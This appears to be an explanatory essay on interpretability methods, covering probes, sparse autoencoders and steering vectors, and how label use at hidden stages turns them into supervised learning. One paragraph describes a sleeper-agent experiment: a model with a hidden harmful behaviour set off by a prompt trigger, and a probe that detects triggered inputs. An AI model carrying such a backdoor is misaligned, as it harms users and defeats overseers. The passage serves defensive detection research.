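# Interpretability methods that win by using labels: when they become ordinary supervised learning, and how to test for more

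## Where labels enter an interpretability method

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does, by examining the network's internals as well as its outputs. Each layer of a language model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Researchers search these activations for concepts, which are properties of inputs or outputs that a person can name, such as "mentions baseball". They have proposed many methods for doing this, and often judge a method by whether it beats simple baselines at detecting a concept in a model or steering the model's output towards it.

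Some of the winning methods learn from labelled examples of the same concept they are then tested on. A critic can object that such a method is just ordinary supervised learning, which fits a function to examples with known answers, with activations as the input. The strength of this objection depends on how many labels the method used and where they entered it. Some of these entry points are easy to overlook.

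### A baseball detector, with labels and without

Suppose a layer's activations had only two numbers each, instead of the thousands that real ones have. We run four forum posts through the model. Two posts about baseball give the activations (4, 3) and (6, 1), a cooking post gives (1, 4), and a law post gives (1, 2). Someone marks the first two posts "baseball" and the other two "not baseball". Each mark is a target label, which records whether an example has the concept the method will be tested on, no matter who or what made the mark.

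The simplest way to use the four labels is to average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. The baseball posts average (5, 2) and the others (1, 3), so the difference is the direction w = (4, −1). A post's score is its activation h multiplied by w entry by entry, with the products added up. The baseball posts score 13 and 23 and the others 0 and 2, so any cut-off between 2 and 13 separates them. This classifier is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from activations. More often the experimenter finds w by logistic regression, which adjusts w until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. A common measure of a detector is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and this probe gets 1.

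The same w can serve as a steering vector, which an experimenter adds to activations to push the model's output towards a concept. The new activation is h + αw, where α sets the strength. With α = 1, the law post's activation moves from (1, 2) to (5, 1), and its baseball score rises from 2 to 19. Only an experiment can show whether the model then starts writing about baseball.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the same activations and no labels. It is a small network in two parts. The encoder computes z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), where σ sets low values to zero and z has many more entries than h; the decoder computes a reconstruction ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each entry of z is a latent, with one direction that it reads (in the encoder) and one that it writes (in the decoder), and the whole set of directions is a dictionary. In the standard form, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding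 AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field, training minimises the following loss, averaged over a large body of text:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction error. The sum of the latents' sizes, ‖z‖₁, is a charge for activity, and λ sets the rate. Take three latents that write the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The baseball post (4, 3) is 4 of the first plus 3 of the second, at a charge of 7, or 5 of the third alone, at a charge of 5. Both codes reconstruct the post perfectly, and the loss favours the one with a single active latent. (Trainers usually hold every written direction to length one, because the SAE could otherwise dodge the charge with tiny values and long directions.)

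No term in L refers to a concept such as baseball, so *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are not yet known. In a supervised dictionary, by contrast, someone chooses the concepts in advance and fits one direction to labelled examples of each. The dictionary can contain only those chosen concepts, whereas an SAE may find concepts that nobody has named.

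### Five entry points

The most obvious use of labels is to fit the direction, and the toy probe used four labels for this. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detection and steering, supplied 144 labelled examples per concept, half of them positive. Methods fitted to labelled examples beat SAEs on this benchmark.

An SAE learns its directions without labels, but testing it on baseball requires choosing a baseball latent. Suppose the trained encoder gives the third latent the values 5 and 2 on the baseball posts and 1 and 0 on the others. Its AUROC on the four labels is 1, so we choose that latent. This is latent selection, and Wu and colleagues used it in one version of their SAE baseline, with the 144 training examples. Jørgensen and Hansen selected latents using tags that Stack Exchange users had put on their own posts. For each latent, they computed the share of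 a post's tokens on which it was active, counted the post as a positive prediction if the share passed a threshold, and compared the predictions with a tag such as "baseball". After dropping rare tags and latents with little apparent effect on the output, they kept the fifty latent-tag pairs that agreed best. Their SAEs had about 131,000 latents. Selection leaves every direction as unsupervised training made it, but picking the best of that many candidate classifiers by agreement with labels is itself a way of fitting a classifier.

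Labels can also be used to choose hyperparameters. A steering vector has no effect if its strength α is too low and ruins the text if it is too high. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, had a language model rate the outputs partly on how well they included the concept, and then used the best strength on a separate set of instructions. Each of these ratings is a target label on an output. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted an earlier step, the selection procedure, by hand until the concept ratings were good. They tuned it on one layer and seven forums, including sports, and held out another layer and four other forums.

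Naming is the least visible of the five places where labels enter. After training, a latent has only a number, and there are thousands of them, so researchers usually have a language model write the names. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the basic method: show the model texts on which the latent is high and texts on which it is low, ask what the high ones share, then have a model annotate further texts for that concept and measure how well the annotations agree with the latent. A researcher who looks up "baseball" in the resulting list is relying on those judgements. This is weaker supervision than fitting to labels, because nobody had baseball in mind when the latents were named. Naming still matters for a comparison, because a bad name leads the researcher to test the wrong latent. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the existing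 names they used.

Finally, labels enter when the training data is built. AxBench had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write replies that incorporated the concept, and used these as positives. The negatives were ordinary replies from the model under study. The instruction to gpt-4o-mini set the label before the text existed, so nobody labeled the texts by reading them. Because different models wrote the two classes, a classifier could learn to recognize which model wrote a text instead of the intended concept.

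Labels from a language model count as labels even though no person made them. A mark from gpt-4o-mini, like a forum user's tag, brings information about baseball into the method from outside the model under study, and the method's fit depends on that information. Human labels aren't reliably cleaner, since, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out, a user may mention Europe in a post and leave it out of the tags. Machine labels lower the price, to less than $0.00006 per example for Wu and colleagues. A method can therefore use no human annotation and still not be unsupervised.

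A supposedly unsupervised method has hidden supervision if label information reaches it through selection, tuning, naming or data construction. A fair account of the method states its label budget, which is the number of target labels it may use across all stages. The toy SAE and the toy probe each have a label budget of four.

### The argument

This suspicion predates SAEs. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined probes that predicted parts of speech from a language model's representations with high accuracy, and asked whether the model encoded linguistic structure or the probe had "just learned the task". Applied to comparisons between interpretability methods, the argument has three premises.

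1. A method that has used labels of concept c, and then does well on fresh examples, shows that a classifier can decode c from the activations or that a change to the activations can induce c in the output.
2. Any supervised learner with the same labels could show that.
3. A result that would appear whether or not the method had revealed how the model represents c is no evidence that it has.

It follows that the method's win is not evidence that it revealed what the model represents.

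The first premise limits what a good score establishes. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes the model as a function f and the probe as a second function g, which maps the activations at some layer of f to a property. Researchers train f, freeze it, and then train g on a different dataset. The score therefore depends on g and its data as well as on f, and it doesn't establish whether f uses the property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes recovered linguistic properties considerably above chance even when a property was distributed as random noise in the data, so a model can encode information that its task doesn't require.

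Hewitt and Liang tested the second premise with what they call a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict the tags from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. The tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Difference ("selectivity") |
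|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer did almost as well on nonsense as on grammar, so its accuracy on grammar is weak evidence about ELMo. More generally, if the activations preserve the input without loss, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. AxBench shows more directly that most of a probe's success can be matched without access to the model. In detection, a classifier that counted words and never read the model's activations reached a mean AUROC of 0.914, against 0.940 for the linear probe.

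But "any supervised learner" is too strong. The linear probe lost 26 points of accuracy when the tags became random, so something about the arrangement of ELMo's activations did help it with grammar. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that cutting the training set made probes more selective, meaning that the gap between their accuracy on real and random tags grew. The premise holds even less well for steering. A word counter cannot steer at all, and in AxBench, methods trained on identical examples had very different steering results. The linear probe was good at detection but steered worse than the SAEs. The premise is safest for detection with plenty of labels and a flexible classifier.

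Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue against the distinction behind the third premise. They define probing as estimating the mutual information I(T; R) between a label T and a representation R, which is how much knowing R reduces one's uncertainty about T. On this definition, a probe that has learned the task shows that the representation encodes the structure, and one should always use the most accurate probe available. They also point out that processing a sentence cannot add information to it, so the model's representation holds no more information about the label than the sentence did. If no two sentences share a representation, it also holds no less, and every such model "encodes" every property of the text equally well. They conclude that probing may not be well grounded and that the field needs a formal account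 of how easily a classifier can extract a property. Their argument does not justify inferring understanding from a win. If the standard is information, the raw text meets it too, and if the standard is ease of extraction, the result depends partly on the number of labels and the flexibility of the learner.

Reports of probe accuracy therefore need to state a control. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether benchmark questions have leaked into a model's training data, requires both a task with randomised labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of texts. If a method clearly beats both, its labels alone do not explain the result.

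### What the argument leaves standing

Labelled methods have other merits even if winning with them does not establish understanding. They locate a direction at a particular layer, and comparisons between layers can be informative. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at parts of speech than those on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). This suggests that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which explains part of its higher accuracy. The direction a method locates may not be the only one. For example, Barez and colleagues note that a direction that makes a model refuse or comply may be one of several structures that carry the concept of refusal.

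A labelled direction can also have a causal effect, and an experimenter can test for it without caring how the direction came about. One test, amnesic probing, removes the part of an activation that lies along w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

For the baseball post (6, 1), h·w is 23 and ‖w‖² is 17, so h̃ is about (0.59, 2.35) and its baseball score is zero. If the model now fails at tasks that depend on the subject of the post, it was probably using the information along w, although removal can also damage neighbouring concepts. If nothing changes, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues include this kind of evidence in their definition of a feature, which must be causally relevant to its concept as well as predictive of it. A direction fitted to labels can meet that definition, but its detection score does not measure causal relevance.

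Labelled methods also take little work, which matters a good deal when the aim is an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The experimenters asked the model questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and took the difference between its mean activations on prompts where it answered yes and prompts where it answered no. The resulting direction flagged triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, although the fitting examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to triggered and ordinary inputs lying so far apart in activation space that many directions would separate them, so the alarm's success explains very little about the mechanism.

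Researchers who want a contest to bear on understanding have four main remedies.

- No target labels: the method does without them at every stage, selection and tuning included, and only the final scoring uses them.
- Equal budgets: every competitor gets the same label budget, ideally at several sizes, so that a label-budget curve can plot each method's test score against the number of labels it used.
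- Known ground truth: the test uses a system whose ground-truth features, the variables it uses or contains, researchers know because they built it that way or because an outside rule fixes them.
- Held-out concepts: the method may learn from labelled examples of some concepts, and the test scores it on others of which it has seen no labelled example.

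## AxBench: steering vectors trained on labelled examples beat sparse autoencoders

AxBench applies none of these remedies in full. Wu and colleagues built it to test whether editing a language model's activations can compete with the usual ways of controlling the model, prompting and fine-tuning (further training of its weights). The best labelled methods won easily in detection. In steering, the margin depended heavily on how a method used its 144 examples per concept.

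### The contest

AxBench tested the methods on the activations of two layers each in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open-weight language models from Google. For each layer, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from a long list of short descriptions, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations". GPT-4o-mini classified each concept as text, code or mathematics, then wrote 72 positive examples for it by answering instructions from the same category. All 500 concepts shared the same 72 negative examples, which were Gemma's own answers to instructions from all three categories.

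The detection test used about 72 new examples per concept, including some harder negatives. gpt-4o-mini wrote these using words related to the concept, but in another sense. For baseball, one could be a passage about bats in a cave. Each method scored the tokens of a passage, and the AUROC measured how well the combined score separated passages with the concept from those without it.

For steering, the altered model answered ten everyday instructions per concept. Gpt-4o-mini, now acting as judge, rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), for addressing the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

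S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The combined score is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. A fluent, relevant answer that only touches on baseball gets 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. An otherwise perfect answer that never mentions baseball gets 0, as does one that talks only about baseball and ignores the question. AxBench used five of the ten instructions to choose the steering strength and the other five to compute the reported score.

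### From labels to a direction

Difference-in-means is the recipe of the toy baseball probe, applied to tokens instead of whole posts. Let H⁺ be the activations of all tokens in the positive examples and H⁻ those of all tokens in the negative ones. Then

w = (1/|H⁺|) Σ h⁺ − (1/|H⁻|) Σ h⁻

where the first sum runs over H⁺ and the second over H⁻. Wu and colleagues scaled w to length one and used it for detection and steering just as in the toy example. The labels do a single job here, which is to sort the activations into two heaps. Every token in a positive text counts as positive, including "the" and "of". Whatever else distinguishes the two heaps also ends up in w. Besides the difference between the two models that wrote the texts, this can be a difference in genre: a code concept has code on one side and mostly prose on the other.

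ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning), which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, also produces a single unit-length direction w, but learns it by training. It processes each training text as follows.

1. Compute how strongly each token's activation points along w: aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ·w), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.
2. Average the k largest of these values to get m.
3. Add the same push to every token: hᵢ becomes hᵢ + m w.
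4. Run the rest of the model on the altered activations and compute the loss

L = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₍<t₎, x) + λ Σ aᵢ (over tokens outside the top k)

5. Adjust w to lower L, leaving the model's own weights alone.

The first term of the loss is small when the altered model assigns high probability to the reply y given the instruction x. The second penalises activity on tokens outside the top k, similar to the SAE's penalty on activity. For example, take w = (1, 0), k = 2 and three tokens with activations (1, 2), (4, 3) and (6, 1). The values aᵢ are 1, 4 and 6, so the mean of the top two is m = 5. Adding mw to each activation gives (6, 2), (9, 3) and (11, 1). The token with the value 1 is outside the top two, so it adds λ to the loss.

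The same vector w is used both to detect the concept and to steer the model, so the push is zero unless some tokens' activations already point along w. Training therefore favours a direction that is already present in text with the concept and that also makes the model more likely to produce such text. Wu and colleagues describe this as a combination of linear probing and supervised steering, though the loss has no term for classification errors. The label information comes through the replies that gpt-4o-mini wrote to contain the concept. Difference-in-means learns from one label per text, while ReFT-r1 learns from predicting every token of the reply. ReFT-r1 therefore gets far more supervision from the same number of examples, a difference that is missed when the label budget counts only examples.

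### The scores

The averages over the four layers are as follows, with steering scored out of 2.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (low-rank fine-tuning of activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (low-rank fine-tuning of weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
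| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

In the prompting rows, a language model judged the passages directly for the detection task. For the steering task, gpt-4o-mini wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept.

Difference-in-means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 were statistically indistinguishable as detectors, and all three were far ahead of the SAE, though counting words is also nearly enough for detection. At steering, difference-in-means beat the SAE on 58.7% of concepts, with ties counting as half, and on only 52.2% at the deeper layer of the 9B model. The linear probe and the supervised steering vector lost to the SAE despite being trained on labels. ReFT-r1 was the only activation method that won decisively, on 81.8% of concepts.

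### Is ReFT-r1 fine-tuning under another name?

ReFT-r1 is thus the case on which the argument about supervised learning matters most. Its closest relative is LoRA, which keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction to it. For an input x, the layer computes

xW + (x w₁) w₂ᵀ

where w₁ and w₂ are thin matrices. At rank one they are single vectors, so LoRA reads the amount x·w₁ from the input and adds that much of the direction w₂. ReFT-r1 in training does nearly the same with one vector in both roles, at a single layer, and with the amount pooled over the tokens. Wu and colleagues trained LoRA on the same positive replies by the same kind of language-modelling loss. Once training is over, ReFT-r1 steers by adding a constant vector, and Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, compare such a vector to BitFit, a fine-tuning method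 that trains only a bias vector. In form, data and loss, then, ReFT-r1 is a very small case of fine-tuning.

One candidate for a real difference is that ReFT-r1 learns to detect and to steer with the same direction. Later results suggest that the detecting half contributes little to the steering score. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained a constant vector to make the positive replies probable, without the step that reads the activations. It scored 0.504 at layer 20 of the 2B model and 0.633 at layer 20 of the 9B model, against 0.509 and 0.630 for ReFT-r1. (The supervised steering vector in AxBench is the same idea and scored almost nothing, so its failure probably came from the details of training.)

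Another candidate is the restriction to a single direction, which LoRA does not have, but this restriction lowers the score surprisingly little. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a "shift adapter", which only shifts the model's hidden states, scored 0.867 on the 500 concepts for Gemma-2-2B, while a rank-8 LoRA scored 0.914. When used as a probe, the LoRA's internal state also separated the concept from its negatives better than the shift adapter's did. Fine-tuning can therefore supply a detector too, so having one does not distinguish ReFT-r1 from fine-tuning.

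ReFT-r1 does offer a single vector per concept, which a researcher can compare with others. Wu and colleagues trained it on both Gemma models using the same list of concepts. They then fitted an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) from the smaller model's vectors to the larger one's, leaving out the 500 test concepts. In the larger model, the mapped vectors detected those concepts with an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.966 for vectors trained there directly. Their steering score was 0.541, compared with 0.630 for the directly trained vectors. One simple map should not work this well if each vector were an arbitrary fit to its examples. But both sets of vectors came from texts made in the same way, so the map would also transfer shared quirks of those texts. The result is therefore evidence that the two sets of vectors share structure, but it doesn't show how much of that structure comes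 from the concepts themselves.

Heyman and Vandeputte came closer to testing whether such vectors reproduce something that the model does itself. They ran a model with a prompt that asked for a trait, such as sycophancy, and recorded how the prompt changed its activations. They then computed how far the change made by a steering method lay from the change made by the prompt, relative to the size of the latter:

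error = ‖Δ_prompt − Δ_method‖ / ‖Δ_prompt‖

A method that does nothing has an error of 1. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the single-layer methods had errors above 1 at the layer where they intervened, and dropped below 1 only in later layers. The prompt acted strongly on some tokens and hardly at all on others, whereas a constant vector pushes all of them equally. So a vector trained much like ReFT-r1 can steer successfully even when its change at its own layer is a worse match for the prompt's effect than no change at all. This supports the argument's third premise, that the steering score rises whether or not the method has found the mechanism the model uses when someone asks for the concept. It doesn't show that the direction is foreign to the model, since later layers evidently bring the vector's effect closer to the prompt's.

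### What the labelled methods cost, and what they need

Wu and colleagues present the labelled methods as another way of building a dictionary, and they argue for it mostly on practical grounds. The 144 examples for each concept cost about $0.008, so the examples for 16,000 concepts cost about $130. They trained dictionaries of that size with both difference-in-means and ReFT-r1. A user can add a concept by fitting one more vector, without retraining the rest.

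AxBench also varied the number of labelled examples for ReFT-r1 from 6 to 144 on ten concepts. In the earlier layers, detection and steering scores rose with more data and then levelled off, so ReFT-r1 may need fewer than 144 labels. This label-budget curve covers only ReFT-r1, so it doesn't show how an SAE would do with the same labels at each point.

The main limitation Wu and colleagues concede is that a supervised dictionary requires concepts "to be known *a priori*". They also say the two approaches fail for different reasons, since a supervised dictionary depends on a good generator of examples and an SAE depends on a good judge of what its latents respond to. They regard the approaches as complementary.

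AxBench took its list of concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website that publishes language models' guesses at what individual SAE latents respond to. The latents came from GemmaScope, a collection of SAEs for the Gemma models. So the supervised methods fitted better directions for concepts that were first found through unsupervised learning.

The pipeline accepts any set of descriptions, so a person or a language model could write 500 of them without an SAE. But that list would contain what its writer expected to find. AxBench measures how good a direction is for a given concept, so an SAE's score does not reflect its usefulness in suggesting concepts.

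The same list put the SAEs at a disadvantage, because a description that doesn't fit its latent lowers only the SAE's score. The labelled methods learn from examples that gpt-4o-mini wrote to match the description. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions lean towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Most of the detection gap seems to come from descriptions that don't fit their latents, because using the 144 labels to choose the latent raised the SAE's AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, though it did not improve steering. Another disadvantage for the 2B model was that its GemmaScope SAEs were trained on the base model, while AxBench tested the instruction-tuned one.

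### Preference training and the later leaderboard

Wu, Yu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on AxBench, set out to close the gap between steering vectors and prompting. Their method, RePS (reference-free preference steering), learns from pairs. For each of 72 instructions per concept there is a reply yᶜ with the concept and a reply y without it, so the number of labelled replies is again 144. The first half of the objective compares the two replies while the vector is added to the activations:

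Δ⁺ = (β/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x, with w added) − (1/|y|) log p(y | x, with w added)

Here |y| is the length of a reply in tokens. The weight β is never below 1, and grows with how much more probable the unsteered model finds the plain reply. This matters for concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, which a model would hardly ever bring up. The second half, Δ⁻, swaps the replies and takes away the component along w where it is positive:

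h − (ReLU(h·w) / ‖w‖²) w

This does what amnesic probing does, but only to activations that point towards the concept. Training lowers the loss −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss is small if adding w favours the reply with the concept and removing w favours the plain reply.

Averaged over the four AxBench layers, a single vector trained this way scores 0.72, against 0.54 for ReFT-r1. Wu, Yu and colleagues also trained a vector with the ordinary language-modelling loss, using a new hyperparameter search and steering strengths drawn at random during training, and it averaged 0.65. About three-fifths of the improvement therefore comes from better training practice, and the rest from preferences. The search took 72 runs for each combination of method and objective on the Gemma-2 models, and a strict label budget would include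 the labelled examples that guided the search.

One result from the same experiments is evidence against treating steering as just another form of fine-tuning. On the larger Gemma-3-27B, the single RePS vector scored 1.269, while LoRA with the same objective scored 0.982 and LoReFT 0.436. If steering were only a matter of fitting the examples, the more flexible methods should have scored higher. A natural explanation is that a single direction suits the way the model represents these concepts, and that extra freedom leads to overfitting. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that a more thorough hyperparameter search might improve the LoRA and LoReFT scores. Prompting scored higher than all three methods, at 1.547.

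The vectors also suppressed a concept when applied with a negative sign, even when the user told the model to ignore its instructions. With 20 rule-based concepts on Gemma-3-27B, the suppression score was 0.275 for a prompt at the start of the conversation, 0.700 for the language-modelling vector and 0.734 for the RePS vector. The language-modelling vector was trained only to add a concept, so its ability to remove one goes beyond performing well on fresh examples of the training task.

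By May 2026 some activation methods had passed prompting on the original score. Heyman and Vandeputte collected the best results for layer 20 of both Gemma-2 models:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, single vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
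| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

HyperSteer is a network that produces steering vectors from descriptions of concepts. A-PSR, Heyman and Vandeputte's own method, adds one direction at every layer, in an amount it computes separately for each token. Its best version trains these additions to reproduce the activations that a steering prompt causes, so it learns from the model's response to being told about the concept as well as from the usual 72 training examples. In the sycophancy test, A-PSR came closer to the steering prompt's activations from the tenth layer onwards than a reworded prompt did. That comparison is more informative about how prompting works than the score of 1.120 is.

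Other methods tested on AxBench have become larger. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) trains a network with 97.6 million parameters for the 2B model, using AxBench's labelled data for 16,000 concepts. At that scale, comparing the network with a single vector fitted to 144 examples no longer shows which method is better at finding a direction.

The lead over prompting also depends on AxBench's scoring, which penalises irrelevant and clumsy answers but does not check whether steering damages the model in other respects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 steering methods and baselines on 500 AxBench concepts with newly generated examples, and also measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had more side effects overall.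 Methods that train their intervention tended to offer a better trade-off between concept expression and side effects than methods that compute it directly, such as difference-in-means.

### A labelled library inside the model

All of these methods fit directions to an already trained model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead use labels to train the model itself, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B. A pipeline called Atlas extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into a library of over 33,000 concepts. Atlas then trained an annotator to mark passages with these concepts, and the annotator labelled more than a trillion tokens.

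The model has a concept module between its main network and the final layer that scores possible next tokens. The module represents the text partly through the known concepts and partly through an unlabelled channel, which takes up what the library does not cover. These parts add up, and the final layer is linear, so the score of a token y splits exactly. If the final vector is h = k + u + r, with a known part k, an unlabelled part u and a remainder r, and W_y is the final layer's vector for y, then

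h·W_y = k·W_y + u·W_y + r·W_y

and k·W_y splits further into one term per concept. To steer, a user turns a concept's contribution up or down.

Steerling is openly supervised learning, on a much larger scale than AxBench's 144 examples. One objection to probes is that a concept they decode may play no part in the model's computation. This objection is weaker for Steerling, because the concept's term is part of the sum that produces the output. It is harder to guarantee that a unit matches its name. A unit called "baseball" may respond to something broader, and information about baseball may also travel through the unlabelled channel. Earlier generative models of this type use a penalty that pushes the labelled and unlabelled directions apart, and Madsen and colleagues report that the separation improves as their models get larger. They also report average benchmark results within roughly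 10% of open models trained with 2 to 16 times the compute. These are the developer's own measurements.

Atlas gets its list of concepts from documents, so a supervised library doesn't need an SAE to propose them. But the tags describe what texts are about, and a model may rely on distinctions that no reader would think to tag. In Steerling, those distinctions have to go into the unlabelled channel, and somebody still has to work out what they mean, as with an SAE's latents.

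## Choosing sparse autoencoder features with labelled data

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels, but the method becomes supervised when we use labelled examples to choose the latent that represents a concept such as baseball. Choosing a latent is weaker supervision than fitting a direction from scratch, and we can calculate the difference with simple arithmetic.

### Better detection, no better steering

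In AxBench, the plain SAE baseline used the latent whose published description had supplied the concept. The labelled version, SAE-A, did not use the descriptions. Wu and colleagues ran a concept's 144 training examples through the SAE, scored each latent on each text by its highest value on any token, and kept the latent with the highest AUROC.

| | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
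|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, SAE | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |
| Detection, SAE-A | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Steering, SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Steering, SAE-A | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |

Labels brought the SAE level with the word counter in detection (0.914) and left steering slightly worse.

The main reason is probably that a latent's AUROC depends only on its encoder direction, while steering adds its decoder direction. SAE training links the two only through reconstruction, so the decoder direction is trained to help rebuild the activation, regardless of its effect on later layers.

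Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often the two roles coincide. They applied the logit lens to each latent, multiplying its written direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, and listed the twenty highest-scoring tokens. A latent's input score is the fraction of its top-activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score measures whether boosting the latent makes the model predict a token from the list. In both Gemma-2 models, most latents that scored high on one measure scored near zero on the other. High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones.

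One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues boosted it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consists of forms of "hair". Boosting it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Selection by AUROC can identify latents like the first but not latents like the second.

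AxBench's training data may add to the problem. A latent that only detects which model wrote a text could get a high AUROC for almost any concept. It would keep much of that AUROC on the test examples, because the same two models wrote them. Steering with it would change the style of the answer but score zero for the concept.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, the latents that correlate best with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering towards it. Part of the difficulty is that SAEs often split one concept among several similar latents. Latents with directions close to a supervised probe's steered about equally well, which suggests also using the neighbours of a top-scoring latent.

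### The arithmetic of selection

The SAE for Gemma-2-2B in AxBench has 16,384 (2¹⁴) latents, so the choice of one latent can contain at most 14 bits of information from the labels.

With few labels, even this much freedom is enough to fit noise. If latents unrelated to baseball are each active on any given text with probability ½, one of them agrees with all n labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of perfect fits among N such latents is N/2ⁿ. With 16,384 latents and 10 labelled examples, this is 16,384/1,024 = 16. Finding a latent that sorts all ten posts correctly is therefore almost no evidence that it tracks baseball. With 20 examples the expected number is 1/64, so a perfect fit is unlikely to be due to chance.

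AxBench ranked latents by their AUROC on 144 examples, 72 positive and 72 negative. If 16,384 latents scored these texts at random, the best AUROC would be about 0.69, but the same latent would get 0.5 on fresh examples. SAE-A's AUROC on fresh examples was 0.917, far higher than chance would produce.

A union bound gives a more general limit. Suppose each latent has a fixed threshold, making it a classifier with some accuracy.

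1. For one latent chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that its accuracy on n random examples exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²).
2. The probability that this happens to at least one of N latents is at most the sum of the N separate probabilities, N·exp(−2nε²).
3. Setting this sum equal to a small δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(N/δ) / 2n )

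With probability at least 1 − δ, no latent's training accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε, including the latent the experimenter picks. For N = 16,384 latents and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.56 with 20 examples, 0.21 with 144 and 0.08 with 1,000. Dictionary size has little effect because only its logarithm enters the bound. With 131,072 latents, ε is still only 0.23 at 144 examples. The bound requires the N latents to be fixed before anyone looks at the labels. An SAE trained without labels meets this condition, which is an advantage of unsupervised training.

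A linear probe on the same activations has 2,304 weights and an offset, so it can fit any labelling of up to 2,305 points in general position. On 144 examples it can therefore fit all 144 bits of the labels, compared with 14 for selection, and a perfect training score is no evidence that the probe will work on new examples. The corresponding generalisation bound is uninformative until the examples far outnumber the weights. Real probes do much better than this worst case because regularisation keeps the weights small and concepts often lie along directions in which activations vary a great deal. With 144 labels, AxBench's probe outperformed SAE-A on fresh examples.

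Selecting a latent carries less risk of overfitting than training a probe, but the best linear probe is at least as good as the best latent, since each latent is itself a linear classifier. If the dictionary contains a good latent for the concept, selection should help most when labels are few, and its advantage should shrink or reverse as labels accumulate. Researchers have since tested this prediction on 113 probing tasks. Earlier research on disentangled representations also needed labels to choose among models trained without them.

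### Tuning the strength is also supervision

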